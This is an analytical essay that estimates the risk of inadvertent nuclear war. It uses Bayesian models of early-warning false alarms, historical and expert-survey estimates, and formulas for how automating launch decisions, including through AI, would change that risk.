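People can improve on the sensors if they know something the sensors do not measure. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the alarm of September 1983, thought it unlikely that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. The likelihood ratio is then 1/50, which lowers a 50% probability of attack to about 2%.

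Petrov's argument depends on its assumption about how an enemy would attack. A strike meant to kill a country's leaders before they could respond might use very few missiles. If 1 in 5 attacks would be that small, the probability of an attack falls only to 29%.

Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that Petrov also knew the warning system was new and relatively untested. This knowledge concerns the sensor's error rate, not the enemy's plans. If Petrov had thought the system gave a false alarm in one reading out of ten, its likelihood ratio would have been about 10 instead of 990. A computer programmed with the designers' error rate would have treated the same signal as much stronger evidence of an attack.

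A person's confirmation of an alarm also has a likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the person confirms a real attack divided by the chance that they confirm a false alarm. An officer who confirms 95% of real attacks and 10% of false alarms has a ratio of 9.5, so confirmation raises the probability of an attack from 50% to 90%. If the officer instead confirms 99% of real attacks and 95% of false alarms, the ratio is 1.04 and the probability rises only to 51%, so this officer adds almost no information despite formally serving as a human check.

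Officers are most likely to repeat the machine's errors when they see only its verdict and have a few minutes to pass it on. In a description published by Arms Control Wonk (2007), Blair called the American and Russian procedures "going to war by checklist", with little margin for human error or technical malfunction. Telephoning the sensor site or looking at raw data that arrives by another route, as officers did in 1979, gives a person evidence that can be wrong for different reasons than the machine's verdict. News of a diplomatic crisis may not add independent evidence if the system has already included it in the prior.

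The idea of dividing this work between people and computers dates back to at least 1964, when Edwards and Phillips treated people as a source of probabilities in *Man as transducer for probabilities in Bayesian command and control systems*. To contribute in this way, an officer has to know which evidence the computer has already used. Otherwise, he or she cannot tell whether a doubt about the computer's verdict is new information. Messmer points out that it is difficult to understand how a neural network, a type of AI that learns patterns from data, reaches its decisions. SIPRI adds that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. Experiments can measure how far people defer to machines, but the officer's information also depends on what the designers put on the screen.

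### AI and rare attacks

AI is likely to enter the American nuclear system first through early-warning sensors and decision support, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes an optimistic scenario in which AI processes far more data in a short time and reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. Messmer adds that faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide, which would let a second sensor report before the deadline.

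The two improvements have very different effects on how strongly an alarm justifies belief in an attack. If AI raised the example sensor's detection rate from 99% to 99.99%, one alarm in a calm period would still justify a belief of only 0.1%. If it made false alarms ten times rarer, the figure would rise to 1%. Officers would benefit from facing a tenth as many false alarms, but 99 out of 100 alarms would still be false. For a single alarm to justify a belief of 50%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million readings, the same as the prior.

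A better sensor can also make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose a leader will launch once the probability of an attack reaches 90%. In the crisis example, an alarm from the old sensor raises the probability to 50%, so the leader waits for more evidence. An alarm from the improved sensor raises it to 91%, and the leader launches. The 91% is correct if the crisis prior of one in a thousand is right. But if the leader has misread the crisis and the true prior is still one in a million, 99% of the improved sensor's alarms are false, and the leader starts a war that the old sensor's uncertainty would have prevented. Better sensors reduce the danger more reliably when leaders still require a second source.

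The improvement is also hard to verify. Engineers can test for false alarms in peacetime, when quiet readings are plentiful. Three million readings without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in a million. But this would be weak evidence of the rate in a crisis, when the sensors would be operating in conditions that have rarely occurred. Messmer thinks that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misinterpret signals in a nuclear one. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI could produce false conclusions that appear accurate. In Bayesian terms, the computer would report a likelihood ratio much larger than the true one.

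Designers also have to decide whether to focus on reducing missed attacks or false alarms. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom (2026) cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI. Unlike American military analysts, the Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks. Several Chinese analysts now expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and allow more time for decisions. Richter and Tom think China probably does not require dual phenomenology, though they concede that outsiders cannot judge this with high confidence.

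They worry mainly about data fusion, in which software combines readings from several kinds of sensor into one verdict. Bayes' rule combines evidence this way, and fusion can reduce noise and keep the system working when one sensor fails. But if the software reports only its conclusion, an officer cannot tell whether satellites and radars both support it or a faulty sensor has outweighed the others.

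Hayes makes a related criticism of the American instruction on missile warning, which repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information. He argues that a system built on this requirement is often misleading, if not delusional, because real information is usually degraded. An assessment that combines data from several sensors can look unambiguous even when the sensors disagree.

Richter and Tom suggest that separate AI assessments for each type of sensor would be a sign that China wants independent confirmation. Such a system could show officers one likelihood ratio for the satellites and another for the radars. But if engineers had trained both assessment programs on the same simulated attacks, agreement between the ratios would be weaker evidence than it looked, because an error in the simulation could skew both.

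## Estimates from history and from expert forecasts

The models described so far follow a false alarm from a sensor to a launch order. Other researchers instead estimate the probability of nuclear war from the crises and quiet years of the nuclear age, or ask well-informed people to estimate it. Most of the resulting figures cover nuclear war from any cause, not just inadvertent war.

### Hellman's 1% a year

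Martin Hellman argues that there can be evidence about the risk of a disaster that has never happened, because the first steps towards it may have happened many times. His example is Concorde, which had no fatal accident before July 2000. Hellman notes that its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of the subsonic fleet, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Engineers could have estimated the two remaining steps, a fire and a crash, from the records of other aircraft.

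In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he applied the same idea to crises like the one over Cuba in 1962:

full-scale wars per year = crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war

Hellman assumed one such crisis every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, and put each of the two chances between 10% and 50%. That gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year for full-scale war, and 0.2% to 1% for any nuclear use. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* gives the range for any nuclear use as 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the last figure is probably a misprint for 1 in 100.

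Hellman's two probabilities are hard to defend. In later work, he suggests about a 25% chance that the Soviet submarine B-59 would have fired its nuclear torpedo, since one of the two officers reportedly wanted to. He gets 50% in a similar way for a 1999 dispute at Pristina airport, where a British general refused an American general's order because it might have led to fighting with Russian troops. Two officers are a very small sample. Historians also remember these incidents because somebody disagreed, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often officers would go ahead.

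In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) reached his better-known figure of about 1% a year by a simpler argument. At 10% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 60 years would be less than 1 in 500, so 10% is almost surely too high. At 0.1% a year, the world could expect to continue its present policies for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war, which he finds too optimistic, so he settles on 1%. He claims only that this is the right order of magnitude, and gives a range of 0.3% to 3%.

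The evidence supports the upper end of this argument much better than the lower end. If the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of 60 years without a nuclear war would be 94%, so the record gives no reason to reject that figure. Hellman has informally asked about 1,000 people, and the vast majority agreed that 0.1% seems too low, but this shows only that they share his intuition.

He also thinks that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk since 1955. At 1% a year, the 66 years he counts add up to 0.66 expected wars, so the risk in that month would have been more than about 6%. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, which would place most of the era's risk in that month. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said 1 in 100. Douglas Dillon, who sat on the same crisis committee, recalled no real risk of a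 nuclear exchange, while Defense Secretary Robert McNamara remembered thinking he might not live out the week.

### What quiet years can establish

Barrett and colleagues checked their fault tree against 37 quiet years, which rule out anything above about 8% a year at the 95% level. For n quiet years, the same limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Extending their count to 2026 makes it 51 years and lowers the limit to about 6%. The extra years still do little to separate the estimates below it.

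| Annual probability of war | Chance of 51 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 6% | 4% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

Someone who began by considering annual probabilities of 1% and 0.01% equally likely should now favour 0.01% by only 1.7 to 1. It would take about 300 years without an inadvertent nuclear war to favour it by 20 to 1.

### Lundgren's three pathways

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, tried to learn more from the same history by using Bayes' rule. He estimated a 60.9% probability of nuclear war over the 66 years after 1945. The estimate is for a rerun of history under the same conditions, since the actual outcome is known. He considered three pathways to war.

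| Pathway | Starting assumptions | What happened | Probability of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis leads directly to war | 21.3% for the Cuban crisis, midway between Kennedy's odds and Bundy's; all other crises together as dangerous as Cuba | No war | 14.3% |
| A mishap looks like an attack | 10% chance that leaders mistake a standard mishap for enemy action | One mistake in 100 standard mishaps | 34.9% |
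| A general conventional war turns nuclear | 2.5% a year for such a war without nuclear weapons; 65% chance that it turns nuclear | No such war | 19.2% |

The first two pathways combine to give 44.3%. The 60.9% figure also includes the third pathway and allows for crises that might have come at a worse time. The last Cold War crisis on Lundgren's list was in 1973, and the first known alarm that might have led to a launch on warning was in 1979. Lundgren estimates that the Cuban crisis had a 14.1% chance of ending in nuclear war, but that the same crisis during the launch-on-warning years would have had a 36.9% chance, mostly because of false alarms.

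This timing also weakens the argument from quiet years. The 51 years since 1975 include no superpower crisis on the scale of Cuba, so they don't show how launch on warning would work under that kind of pressure. If risk should be counted per crisis instead of per year, the sample is tiny. Two crises that ended peacefully are consistent, at the 95% level, with a chance of war as high as 78% in each.

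The mishap pathway is the closest to inadvertent war, although it also includes mishaps that leaders might have mistaken for a conventional attack. Lundgren started from a published list of 20 American mishaps, assumed about as many on the Soviet side, and weighted each by how easily it could pass for enemy action. A false missile warning counts ten times as much as an ordinary peacetime mishap. He records only one mistake, the Soviet alarm of September 1983. Petrov reported that alarm as false, but Lundgren counts it on the grounds that the Soviet system had failed and Petrov had departed from procedure. Excluding it lowers the pathway's probability from 34.9% to 14.6%.

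The prior matters as much as the incidents. Suppose an analyst knows only that n years have passed without a nuclear war, and begins by treating every annual probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that a rerun of those n years would include a war is

n/(2n + 1)

which is close to 50% whether n is 20 or 2,000. An analyst can therefore get a result near a coin flip without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Lundgren's default is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1. It lowers the figure to 29%. But if the analyst splits nuclear war into three pathways and gives each its own Jeffreys prior, the combined figure rises to about 65%, though the history is exactly the same.

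Lundgren's priors are more informative than these, but some of the information is unreliable. His rate of 2.5% a year for general wars comes from two wars between 1855 and 1945. He notes that the rate varied from 0.8% to 6% across three longer periods since 1495. With the rest of his calculation unchanged, those rates would give about 11% and 23% for the third pathway, instead of 19%. When he halved or doubled all ten of his main inputs in the direction that lowered the risk, his estimate fell from 60.9% to 16.4%, and when he moved them all the other way, it rose to 94.7%.

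### Asking experts and forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The respondents estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters, or about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

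They also asked about inadvertent war separately, using the definition from Barrett and colleagues. The median expert gave a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation somewhere in the world before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.1%. These are about 0.2% and 0.02% a year. The experts' median was slightly higher for an inadvertent detonation than for a deliberate one, while the superforecasters thought a deliberate one was five times as likely.

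Respondents did not seem to think an inadvertent launch would usually start an all-out war. The median expert would triple their forecast of a catastrophe if such a launch happened, so a forecast of 5% would rise to only 15%. Many may have been thinking of a limited exchange or countries with small arsenals.

PAX sapiens asked 20 experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030, and they gave 1.3%. PAX sapiens takes reassurance from a 1% figure in the 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues, but the 1% medians in that survey are for different events, such as the superforecasters' median probability of 10 million deaths anywhere by 2045.

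The PAX sapiens team then built a causal network in which a regional crisis can affect the risk only by prompting the United States to deploy nuclear weapons in the region. The risk is 3.4% if the United States deploys them, so no crisis in the model can raise it above that. A Chinese takeover of Taiwan raises it only to 2%. The network leaves out early-warning failures.

*Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) found that 22% of 447 strategists and foresight specialists expect a state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon within ten years. This figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of nuclear use. If all 447 had put the chance at 30%, probably none would have said they expected it.

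The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, attended by 36 experts and forecasters. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, in which 25 people had already died. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each step of escalation to the next: 100 more deaths, an adversary nuclear alert, adversary nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. The results are therefore probabilities of escalation once a crisis has begun, and converting them into annual risks requires knowing how often such crises happen.

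In one of the Chinese scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out war differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the scenario ran once a second, such a war would be expected after about 11 seconds by one participant's figures and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Part of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. Someone who gives each step a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 overall, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. Hellman's chain shows the same effect on a smaller scale, where two probabilities that each vary by a factor of 5 produce a result that varies by a factor of 25.

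Participants also implied that, if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40% to 45% chance that it did so before 100 more people had died. If so, forces could be on alert quite early in a crisis, and leaders could be more ready to believe a false alarm.

### How far to trust the surveys

The Carnegie organisers asked participants to discuss their reasoning without revealing their numbers, so that nobody would anchor on someone else's estimate. The estimates probably varied more than they would have if participants had shared them, but agreement reached through social pressure would not have made them more accurate. Anchoring can also happen before a survey begins. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* notes that individual estimates tend to cluster at 1% and 50%, which suggests that people favour familiar numbers. Experts may also have read earlier estimates such as Hellman's,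 in which case a similar answer from them adds little support for those estimates.

There is also no good way to check who is right. Most of the evidence that some forecasters are reliably better than others comes from questions about the next one to six months. In the Lugar survey of 2005, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that was the more likely outcome even if 20% was correct. Even in 2045, one outcome will not show whether 5% or 1% was the better forecast.

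Hellman uses a constant rate because nobody can predict when the next crisis will come. This is reasonable for a long-run average, but it makes the figure a poor guide to any particular year, and to the long run as well if warning systems or the number of nuclear states change.

### Whether any number is defensible

Some specialists doubt that anyone should give these estimates. James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, values forecasting in general but was publicly sceptical of estimates of nuclear use during Russia's invasion of Ukraine. James Scouras, who wrote *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, questions the validity of all the estimates he reviewed because they differ widely and rest on intuition or simple analysis. But Hellman credits Scouras with suggesting that he estimate only to the nearest power of ten, so the two disagree less than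 this criticism implies.

The usual reply is that governments already act on such probabilities, whether or not they write them down. The journalist Bob Woodward, cited by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reported that American intelligence agencies in 2022 saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded his troops in Kherson. Fear of nuclear use also made the United States more reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious.

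Estimates given in words instead of numbers can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success at 30% and described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took it to mean the odds were good.

These examples make a good case for estimating probabilities when a leader faces a specific decision. The case is weaker for estimating an annual rate of nuclear war, which none of the decisions required. Hellman's best defence of the annual figure is that it does not need to be precise. Even 0.1% a year adds up to almost 10% over a century, so anyone who finds that unacceptable can agree that the risk is too high without settling on a number. This argument does not help evaluate a remedy that lowers the risk of inadvertent war but raises the risk of deliberate war, because a single figure for all causes does not separate the two.

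### Comparison with the fault tree

The table converts the main estimates to annual probabilities.

| Estimate | Event | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, mean | Inadvertent war between the United States and Russia | 2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war from any cause | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
| Lundgren, all pathways | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% |
| Lundgren, mishaps only | Nuclear war after a mishap during the Cold War | 1% |
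| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Inadvertent detonation anywhere | 0.2% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Inadvertent detonation anywhere | 0.02% |

Some of the gaps come from differences in definition. Lundgren assigned all the risk to the 44 years of the Cold War; averaging over the full 66 years would lower his rates by a third. The survey figures are about the near future, and a catastrophe with 10 million deaths is a narrower event than a nuclear war of any size.

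Other gaps are real disagreements. Hellman's central figure for the risk of war from all causes is half the fault tree's mean for inadvertent war alone, although the risk from all causes cannot be the smaller of the two. The two ranges overlap, so both estimates could be roughly right. The experts' figure for an inadvertent detonation is harder to reconcile with the fault tree, because it is only about a tenth as high even though it covers every nuclear state.

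The most likely source of that gap is the fault tree's assumption that a leader who receives a top-level false alarm will launch a third to a half of the time. With everything else unchanged, that chance would have to be about 1 in 20 for the fault tree's mean to fall to the experts' 0.2%, and about 1 in 300 for it to match the superforecasters' estimate.

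## Models in which a machine takes over a decision stage

The fault tree and the forecasters disagree mainly about how often a leader would launch on a false alarm. If a machine makes that decision, the state that programmed it knows the rule for launching, but someone still has to estimate how often a false alarm would satisfy that rule.

### Two arsenals that act as one

*Self-Activation of the World Nuclear Weapons System* (Bereanu, 1983) models the most extreme design, in which no person can stop an alarm from leading to a launch. Bereanu, a statistician in Bucharest, had published a first version in 1981. Bereanu argued that two nuclear arsenals in an arms race gradually become a single "randomly self-activating stockpile", because states were relying more on computers, whose software always contains errors, and missiles were reaching their targets faster.

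Marsh describes the model as joining four systems: American warning, American launch, Soviet warning and Soviet launch. A false alarm in the American warning system triggers an American launch. The Soviet warning system then detects real missiles and triggers a Soviet launch, so only the first launch is a mistake.

Let a and b be the yearly rates at which two countries' automated warning systems wrongly launch their own missiles. Either error is enough to start a war, so wars begin at a rate of a + b. If the two rates are equal and one country puts a person between warning and launch who lets through only 1 false alarm in 100, the total falls from 2a to 1.01a. Even a perfect human check in one country would remove only half of the risk while the other country's system stays automatic.

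Bereanu also found that faster weapon delivery could drastically raise the probability of self-activation. The deadline formula gives a similar result. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, having five fewer minutes to decide makes unresolved alarms about four times as common.

The boldest claim in the 1983 paper is that, under certain conditions, the arms race leads to self-activation with probability 1. Bereanu concluded that the saying "we shall have to live with nuclear weapons" contradicts itself. The general condition for such a result is easy to derive. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the probabilities of war in successive years, the chance of peace for n years is

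(1 − u₁) × (1 − u₂) × … × (1 − uₙ)

The chance of continued peace shrinks to zero over time if the sum of the yearly probabilities of war grows without limit, as it does when the yearly risk is constant. At 1% a year, the chance of peace is 37% after a century and 0.004% after a thousand years.

But Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989) that if the yearly risk falls by a constant factor, the eventual probability of war stays below 1. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.2 and the chance that war ever happens is about 18%. War still becomes certain in the long run if the reductions shrink too quickly. If the first cut is 5% and each later percentage cut is nine-tenths of the one before, the risk levels off at about 0.6% a year.

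"Probability 1" is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, because a constant risk of one in a million a year also leads to war with probability 1, after an average wait of a million years. Bereanu's argument also depends on how high the annual risk is, which depends on whether the four systems are actually connected.

Marsh denied that they were, because separate computers controlled the American missiles and people judged the warning data at every step. This is a good objection to the model as a description of the United States in 1985. It is weaker if the model is read as a forecast, and Marsh noted that Bereanu expected people to hand more and more of the decision to computers.

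The objection is even weaker for the Soviet half of the model. Marsh wrote that automatic or quick-launch systems were a leading design goal for Soviet land-based missiles. She also quoted Anatoly Alexandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who announced in 1983 that the Soviet Union would adopt automatic massive retaliation if the United States deployed new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. She thought it unimaginable that the Soviet Union would operate its forces in a launch-on-warning mode in peacetime, but did not say the same about a crisis.

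People can also couple two arsenals. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Paul Bracken wrote that the superpowers' forces had in some respects combined into one gigantic system, because each side's sensors picked up the other's alerts almost immediately. In April 1978, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft, and the submarines soon moved away. Bracken thought that dispersing bombers during a crisis might instead look like preparation for an attack.

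This coupling behaves like a chain reaction. Let k be the average number of further alerts that one alert provokes on either side. If k is below 1, a single false alarm leads on average to 1/(1 − k) alerts in total, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, the chain can keep growing. In 1978 the Soviets responded by withdrawing, so the chain stopped. In these terms, Bracken's worry is that k rises during an alert, when commanders remove the checks that normally dampen these reactions. Software that responded to alerts automatically could raise k further, even if only people could order a launch.

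### The Dead Hand tree

The best-known system for automating part of a launch is the Soviet Dead Hand, also called Perimeter. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the link to the leadership still worked. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

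The machine gave a Soviet official the authority to launch, and the official decided whether to use it. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan similarly delegated launch authority to commanders in various circumstances, but in the Soviet system a sensor reading and a dead communications line activated the official's authority.

Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* includes a fault tree in which a mistaken launch through this system occurs only if all the conditions in the table hold.

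| Gate | Evidence that could give a probability |
|---|---|
| A working system exists (E) | Intelligence about Russian forces |
| Russia perceives a crisis, or is in a conventional war with the United States (C) | The history of crises |
| Russian leaders switch the system on (A) | Russian records |
| Something resembles a nuclear explosion near Moscow (X) | Counts of meteoroids; surveys about nuclear terrorism |
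| Communications with the leadership fail at about the same time (K) | Russian records of outages |
| The operator lets the launch proceed (O) | Almost none |

The published tree has no probabilities. With them, and if the conditions are independent, it would give

mistaken launches per year = E × C × A × X × K × O

where X is a yearly rate, C is a fraction of time, and the other letters are probabilities.

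The first gate depends on how far Russia has deployed the procedures, which outsiders do not know. Barrett reports that Bruce Blair thought Russia had developed them but only partly deployed them, while other analysts believed the deployment went further.

In the 2013 model, the two countries are in crisis about 0.16% of the time. That figure is probably too low here, because only Russia has to perceive the crisis and the model leaves out one-sided scares like the one over the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983. Barrett says Russian leaders would usually keep the system off when tensions were low. If they left it on permanently, the exposure would be more than 600 times as great as if they used it only 0.16% of the time.

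The rate of meteoroid explosions is the easiest part of the tree to estimate. About eight meteoroids a year explode over the Earth with the energy of at least 1 kiloton of TNT, and about one a year with at least 20 kilotons. In October 1990, American satellites registered an explosion over the central Pacific as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish that it was an asteroid.

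If meteoroid explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one of at least 1 kiloton happens within 100 km of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. Crises take up 0.16% of the time, so such an explosion would happen during a crisis about once in 1.3 million years on average, and communications would still have to fail. Meteoroids therefore add almost nothing to the risk, so nearly all of it must come from human causes, for which there is much less data.

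The tree includes one such cause, a terrorist nuclear bomb in Moscow, but probably understates it. The gate for lost communications lists cyberattacks, crime and technical accidents but not the explosion itself, even though the bomb cuts the bunker's links to headquarters in the scenario Barrett wrote to illustrate the tree. A bomb near the command posts would then satisfy both gates, so K should be close to 1 in that case. An attack by a third country, such as China, could also satisfy both. Barrett discusses that danger but does not give it a branch.

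The last safeguard is the human check. In Barrett's scenario, the official feels the blast, sees that the system has registered a nuclear explosion, and knows that the lines are dead. The official has about an hour to decide, much longer than a president has under launch on warning. The extra time helps only if it brings new evidence, such as a radio broadcast from a surviving city. But the blast has also cut off radio and television, so the official gets no further information.

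### Four ways to add automation to a model

Bereanu removed every person from the chain, and Barrett kept one at the end. Most real proposals fall somewhere between these, and the deadline formula can represent them with one extra term:

mistaken launches per year = r × exp(−w/y) × q + f

As before, r is the yearly number of false alarms, w the decision time, y the mean resolution time, and q the chance of a launch on an unresolved alarm. The new term, f, is the yearly rate of common-cause failures that get past every check.

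Automation can change any of these parameters. A machine that takes over a human decision may raise q towards 1. New detection software may use a different alarm threshold, which changes r. Faster processing may lengthen w or shorten y. Connecting the stages through shared software may raise f.

The table applies each change to the earlier example of a 30-day crisis, with 255 alarms a year, 11 minutes to decide and 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm. It assumes a leader would launch on one unresolved alarm in ten.

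| Change | Chance of a mistaken launch in the crisis |
|---|---|
| No automation | 8.6% |
| A machine launches on every unresolved alarm | 60% |
| A higher threshold halves the number of false alarms | 4.4% |
| Faster processing adds 3 minutes of decision time | 3.8% |
| One alarm in 1,000 comes from a fault that defeats every check | 10.5% |

The table leaves out the extra missed attacks that a higher threshold would cause. The common-cause failure adds only about two percentage points, but neither extra time nor a more cautious leader would reduce that part of the risk.

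Recent writing on AI in nuclear command mostly describes where AI could be used and what could go wrong, so a modeller has to translate it into the formula's terms. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) identify strategic warning, targeting and decision support as the three main areas of use. AI in warning systems mainly affects r, w and y. Targeting is not in the formula, since it concerns what a state can hit, but better targeting could raise an opponent's q by making that opponent fear a first strike.

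Decision support is the hardest to represent. Su and colleagues warn that corrupted training data could skew a system's output, and that users might not notice because they cannot see how the system reached its conclusion. If the same program advises the warning centre, the military command and the president, they could all receive the same wrong recommendation. A model that multiplies three separate probabilities for them would understate the risk, and the shared error belongs in f.

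Su and colleagues also point out that states broadly agree on keeping human control over nuclear decisions but haven't defined it. The definition greatly affects the formula's result. In one common usage, a person "in the loop" must approve a launch, while a person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can veto it. If time runs out while officers are still checking an alarm, the first arrangement leads to a launch only if someone approves it, whereas under the second the machine launches unless someone intervenes. In the example, a supervisor who never used the veto without proof that the alarm was false would face the 60% risk in the table, even though a human was officially in control.

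AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine, but that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to start a war. If so, the second row of the table matters less than changes in the evidence and time leaders have. A model that represented automation only by setting q to 1 would leave out those changes.

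### Replacing the leader

In the 2013 fault tree, replacing the leader with a machine that launched on every top-level alarm would raise the mean risk from 2% a year to about 5%. Barrett and colleagues estimated the leader's chance of launching with their zero-case rule, which gives an average of 1/3 in calm periods and 1/2 in a crisis. The machine would raise both to 1, which would triple the mean risk in calm periods and double it in crises. Calm periods and crises each contribute about one percentage point to the original 2%, so their contributions would rise to about three and two points.

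Removing the last person who can say no increases the risk only two or three times here, because a model that starts from 1/3 and 1/2 cannot produce a larger increase. Those starting values assume almost complete ignorance about leaders. If leaders are more cautious than the values imply, replacing them with a machine multiplies the risk by much more.

| Chance that a leader launches on a top-level false alarm | Mean risk with the leader | Mean risk with the machine | Increase |
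|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 in calm, 1/2 in crisis | 2% a year | 5% a year | 2.5 times |
| 1 in 20 | 0.25% | 5% | 20 times |
| 1 in 100 | 0.05% | 5% | 100 times |
| 1 in 300 | 0.017% | 5% | 300 times |

The risk with the machine is the same in every row because it equals the rate at which false alarms reach the final decision stage. Anyone who accepts the fault tree's alarm rates but thinks its 2% figure is too high because presidents are careful should be especially worried about replacing them with a machine.

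The history of alarms gives a rough check on the 5% rate, which implies about 2.5 top-level false alarms in the 51 years since 1975. Barrett and colleagues knew of one, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which is compatible with the estimate. A machine programmed to launch on every such alarm would have started a nuclear war in 1995.

Making the same substitution one stage earlier multiplies the risk by much more. In the simplified version of the calm branch, with two serious alarms a year, officers promote an average of 1 alarm in 76 to the top level. Software that promoted every alarm would multiply the calm risk by 76, compared with three for replacing the leader. The rule gives officers more credit because the model's record contains 74 alarms that officers stopped and only one that a leader stopped, so the difference does not show that officers are a better safeguard than presidents.

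Real software would dismiss some alarms, and it might dismiss more than people do. This would be difficult to show from a program's record, because a program applies the same rule every time, whereas different officers on different nights judge alarms somewhat differently. If a program dismisses 74 false alarms because each one shows fewer than ten missiles, it has in effect passed one test 74 times. The zero-case rule would still count these as 74 trials, even though they provide little evidence of how the program would handle a false display of 200 missiles, like the one at NORAD in 1979.

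### Minutes gained and checks lost

Automation often removes a check and saves time in the same step. The formula shows how many minutes are worth a check. Suppose that a share p of false alarms gets past a certain human check. Without it, the remaining officers have m more minutes to find out that an alarm is false. The rate of mistaken launches is proportional to

exp(−w/y) × p

with the check, and to

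exp(−(w + m)/y)

without it. The two are equal when exp(−m/y) = p, or

m = y × ln(1/p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Automation lowers the risk only if it saves more time than this. The original decision time w cancels out, so a state with 5 minutes to decide needs the same saving as one with 20.

| Share of false alarms that gets past the check | Minutes needed if y = 1 | Minutes needed if y = 3.5 | Minutes needed if y = 6 |
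|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 16.1 | 27.6 |

Automation must therefore save a couple of minutes to make up for removing a weak check, and more than half the flight time of an intercontinental missile to make up for removing a good one. The saving needed is smallest where officers already resolve alarms quickly, because each extra minute then eliminates a larger share of the remaining alarms.

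Marsh thought that a Threat Assessment Conference would probably last about a minute if both kinds of sensor had already reported. NORAD held six from 1977 to 1983 and none led to a Missile Attack Conference, so the zero-case rule gives an average pass probability of 1/8. Abolishing the conference would raise the risk unless it saved at least 7.3 minutes, and it would save only about one. Software could replace the conference without raising the risk if it let through no more than about 1 in 6 false alarms. This limit is slightly higher than the conference's 1/8 because the minute saved would offset some of the risk.

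Automating the last step, in which crews check and carry out the order, looks better by this measure. Marsh allowed three to six minutes for it. Crews exist to carry out valid orders, and if they refused only 1 mistaken order in 100, removing them would need to save just two seconds to make up for losing that check. However, the formula leaves out the new danger that a direct electronic connection to the missiles could allow a launch nobody had ordered.

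The break-even times also assume that an alarm that has gone unresolved for some time is as easy to resolve as a new one. With the earlier mix of 95% easy alarms and 5% hard ones, and 11 minutes to decide, making up for the loss of a check that stops half of all alarms would take about 19 extra minutes instead of 2.4. A government would therefore need to know how long its hardest alarms take to resolve before removing a person to save time.

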